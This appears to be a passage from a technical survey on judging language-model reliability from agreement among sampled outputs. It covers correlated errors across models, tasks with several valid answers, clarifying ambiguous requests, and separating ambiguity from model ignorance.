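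Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true-or-false claims, using probes to read the models' verdicts. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. These results are less encouraging than the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found, partly because two models that are both wrong about a true-or-false claim must agree, whereas wrong answers in free text can differ.

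Different models make some of the same mistakes when they write programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write the same missile-launch program using different models and programming languages. They ran 48 of the programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with the 115 inputs expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. For a long, flat triangle, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter and is much smaller than the circle through all three corners.

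Letting three programs vote reduced the mean number of failures from 387 to 131. However, 218 of the 387 came from a single program that failed 10,469 times, and voting easily removes mistakes that only one program makes. Nearly a third of the groups of three still failed, on an average of about 416 inputs and never more than 419. We would expect this if about 18 of the 48 programs shared one mistake, because the mistake wins the vote whenever at least two of the three programs have it.

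A broader test, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), used 12 models, five programming languages and 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain they calculated would occur if the programs failed independently, and the figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt.

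### New prompts and outside checks

Rewording a prompt can reveal an error that depends on a particular phrase, but many errors remain after rewording. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 participants wrote their own prompts for overlapping sets of questions. On 28% of the GPQA questions, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question. Only 2.5 participants tried each question on average, so more prompts might have changed some of these answers.

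Having gpt-4.1-mini reason step by step lowered the error rate among its answers with at least 80% agreement from 39% to 28%, which is still high.

A system can also check whether a model accepts the opposite of a claim. For example, Gorbett and colleagues pair the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 with the claim that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the system can detect the error without knowing which claim is true. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error.

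This check also gives only a lower bound on shared errors. Suppose two models are tested on 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the check detects 6 shared errors. It misses the other 4 because at least one model rejects the true claim. When both models reject it, the check can't distinguish their answers from correct ones.

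Checks that use information from outside the model can catch mistakes that comparing samples misses. In the graph task, 20 samples matched, but running just one program on the user's example exposed a mistake. However, one example tests only one input, and many requests include no example.

### Is this only internal consistency?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that these uncertainty methods are just unsupervised clustering, or sorting data into groups without labels. The methods measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether they are true. The paper's slides illustrate this with a model that gives the same wrong answer, "Sydney", three times when asked for the capital of Australia.

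One objection is that uncertainty should describe what the model believes, so high confidence in "Sydney" accurately reports a false belief. Chen and colleagues accept that this is useful for research but argue that a safeguard has to separate right answers from wrong ones. They also point out that researchers already evaluate uncertainty scores by how well they predict correctness.

The criticism is right about consistent errors. Checking equivalence exactly doesn't solve the problem, because the size of a class of equivalent outputs doesn't show whether that class is correct. When all the samples agree on a wrong answer, an uncertainty threshold can reject it only by also rejecting every correct answer on which all the samples agree.

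Comparing samples can still detect wrong answers that vary from sample to sample, which is all that Farquhar and colleagues claimed for semantic entropy. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and its samples are unanimous on 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. A system that accepts only unanimous answers gives 80 answers, of which 10 are wrong. The error rate falls from 20% to 12.5%, which is an improvement but not enough for choosing a drug dose. The improvement is smaller if consistent errors make up a larger share of the mistakes.

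Less convincingly, Chen and colleagues also use the same category for methods that ask the model whether its answer is true. They compared the 10% of questions that one such method flagged as most uncertain with the 10% that semantic entropy flagged. The overlap (questions flagged by both, divided by questions flagged by either) was 0.08, while two random selections would have an overlap of about 0.05. Methods that flag such different questions are unlikely to be measuring the same thing, so combining them may help.

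### Ten correct programs that all disagree

Samples can also differ and all be right when a request has several correct outputs. Suppose a user asks for a program that prints five tasks in an order that respects their dependencies, where A must come before B, B before C, and D before E. Ten orders are valid, including ABCDE, DEABC and ADBEC.

Suppose a model writes ten programs, and each prints a different valid order. All 45 pairs of outputs differ, the largest class has a share of 0.1, and the entropy is $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. If the model writes each program with equal probability, two independent samples differ with probability 0.9. The incoherence inequality would imply an error of at least 0.45 on this input, but the error is zero.

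The proof by Valentin and colleagues fails at its first step, which assumes that each input $x$ has a single correct output $f^*(x)$. Here the set $V(x)$ of correct outputs has ten members, so two correct programs can return different outputs.

A request can also leave the output for some inputs undefined. If a user asks for the average of a list, one program may return 0 for an empty list while another stops with an error. The outputs differ, but neither program violates the request unless the user specified what to do with an empty list.

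### Equivalence relative to a specification

We can restore the inequality by counting two outputs as the same if they are identical or both belong to $V(x)$. All valid orders then fall into one class. If two outputs don't match, at least one must be invalid, so the probability of a mismatch is at most twice the error. If the request leaves the behavior on some inputs undefined, the system can exclude those inputs when it compares programs.

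The repair requires knowledge of the task. Given two programs, a general equivalence checker can establish that one prints ABCDE and the other prints DEABC. Both are right if the user wanted any valid order, but only ABCDE is right if the user wanted the valid order that comes first alphabetically. The programs are the same in both cases, so analyzing the code alone cannot determine whether the difference matters.

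Comparing samples is also less useful when a system can test whether an output belongs to $V(x)$, because it can then test each program directly and find errors that all the samples share.

Partial knowledge of the task is still useful because the proof only requires a transitive check that puts all valid outputs in one class, even if some invalid ones join them. In the example, a system could sort the letters of each output before comparing. All ten valid orders become ABCDE, so any remaining disagreement proves that a program omitted, repeated or invented a task. But the comparison would miss a program that prints B before A.

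### Turning disagreement into a question

Disagreement may also mean that the request is ambiguous. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of ambiguous programming tasks, the phrase "filtered by" led models to write programs that behave differently, because it can mean either keeping the matching items or removing them. The paper points out that most benchmarks of short functions assume one intended reading. *AmbiSQL* (2025) makes a similar point about database questions, where several readings can be valid but the benchmark supplies only one reference answer. A query that follows another valid reading is counted as an error.

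ClarifyGPT, a system that Jia and colleagues use for comparison, asks the user questions whenever the sampled programs fall into more than one class. This rule misses the graph task, where all 20 programs agreed. It can also trigger questions about a clear request if one sample has a bug.

Even when the rule works, the model has to ask the right question. One task in Jia and colleagues' paper is to write a program that swaps the case of all letters and replaces the vowels. In 90% of samples, DeepSeek-V3's program swapped the case of consonants only. Jia and colleagues had ClarifyGPT ask questions about the task and answer them itself using the task's example. Four of the five questions were irrelevant, and the answer to the fifth was inconclusive. After ClarifyGPT added these clarifications to the task, none of the programs passed.

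Jia and colleagues' system, SpecFix, starts from the programs instead. It looks for a class whose programs satisfy the example, then asks the model for the smallest change to the request that favours this class over the others. Here the model added the word "Additionally", after which every program was correct. If no class satisfies the example, SpecFix first repairs a program until it satisfies the example.

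On two benchmarks, SpecFix changed 24% of the task descriptions and raised the overall success rate by 4.3 percentage points. If the other tasks were unaffected, the success rate on the changed ones rose by about 18 points. Without an example, SpecFix can only favour the most likely reading. That lowers the entropy, but the user may have meant something else.

Asking the user avoids this guess. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) treats an ambiguous question as a set of possible queries with probabilities. Expected information gain is how much an answer reduces entropy on average. Suppose three readings have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.90 nats. A question that separates the first reading from the other two has an expected gain of 0.67 nats, while one that separates the third from the first two has an expected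 gain of only 0.33 nats, so the system should ask the first question.

Some differences between readings don't affect the answer. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) runs the competing queries on the user's database and asks for clarification only if their results differ. In the shop example, a user who asks about "orders from customers in 2023" may want the number of orders or the number of customers. If every customer ordered once, both numbers are 3 and no clarification is needed. This works well for a single answer, but if the shop saves the query for a monthly report, the two readings will give different numbers as soon as a customer orders twice.

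Missing data complicates this test. If an order has no date, the two readings may agree or differ depending on whether the order belongs to 2023. *AskWise* (2026) therefore tests whether the output stays the same across the possible readings and ways to fill in the missing data. A difference on a hypothetical database justifies a question only if that database is consistent with what the user has already said.

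### Ambiguity or ignorance?

A system needs to know why the samples differ to decide whether to ask the user or distrust the model. Researchers call uncertainty *aleatoric* when it comes from variation among valid answers and *epistemic* when it comes from the model's ignorance. Park and Cho's *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* illustrates the difference with the request "Name one way to measure the Hubble constant" (the rate at which the universe expands). Samples that name different valid methods show aleatoric uncertainty, while a sample that suggests tracking the colour of moonlight reflected off asteroids shows epistemic uncertainty.

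Park and Cho treat semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. This is risky, because semantic entropy is also high when a model's answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" are split between Sydney and Canberra, although the question has only one right answer.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, instead compare the model's distribution over classes, $p$, with the true distribution of answers, $p^*$:

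$$\underbrace{-\sum_c p^*_c\ln p_c}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{-\sum_c p^*_c\ln p^*_c}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\sum_c p^*_c\ln\frac{p^*_c}{p_c}}_{\text{ignorance}}$$

If only one answer is right, the ambiguity term is zero and ignorance is $-\ln p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the model gives the correct class. High entropy then guarantees some ignorance, because the correct class can't have a high probability. Low entropy doesn't guarantee low ignorance on a single question, but Tomov and colleagues prove that a model with a low average loss can't often be confidently wrong.

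Suppose a model has an average loss (ignorance) of 0.3, and its entropy is below 0.198 nats on half of the questions. On those confident questions, one class has at least 95% of the probability. If that class is wrong, the correct one has at most 5%, so the loss is at least $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.0. At most about 10% of all questions can have a loss this large, so the model is wrong on at most about a fifth of its confident questions. Measuring the average loss requires known answers, so this guarantee also depends on evidence from outside the samples.

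When several answers are valid, entropy is no longer a reliable measure of a model's ignorance. Tomov and colleagues ask for the name of a princess in *Frozen*. They estimate the true distribution from how often each answer appears in text with the question's subject, and get 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. A model with the same distribution has an entropy of 0.63 nats and zero ignorance. If a question has only one right answer and the model splits 67% to 33%, the entropy is still 0.63 nats, but the ignorance is 0.40 if the more probable answer is right and 1.11 if the less probable one is.

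A perfect equivalence check makes the estimate of the model's distribution $p$ over classes more accurate, but it provides no information about the true distribution $p^*$. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any $p$ over $K$ classes, ignorance could be zero or at least $\ln K$, depending on $p^*$. It is zero if $p^* = p$. If the only right answer is the model's least likely class, that class has probability at most $1/K$ under $p$, so ignorance is at least $\ln K$. The proof takes the classes as given, so the result holds even when outputs are classified without error.

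In their experiments on ambiguous questions, existing methods did little better than chance at estimating ignorance. The methods' scores may still be better at predicting whether an answer is acceptable. A model that always answers "Elsa" is always right, but this definition counts it as extremely ignorant because it never answers "Anna".

Comparing several models adds information but doesn't solve the problem either. *Uncovering Confident Failures* estimates epistemic uncertainty from how much less similar answers from different models are than answers from the same model. This catches a model that always answers "Sydney" if the others answer "Canberra". But if one model always answers "Elsa" and another always answers "Anna", the score will be high even though both are right.

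A system can get more direct evidence of why samples differ by clarifying the request and sampling again. Suppose ten samples split evenly between deleting every copy of a repeated connection and keeping one. If the samples all agree under each reading once the request specifies it, the original split came from the ambiguous request. If they still differ, the cause is the model or some remaining ambiguity. Samples that agree after clarification can still be wrong, because the model may make the same mistake under each reading.
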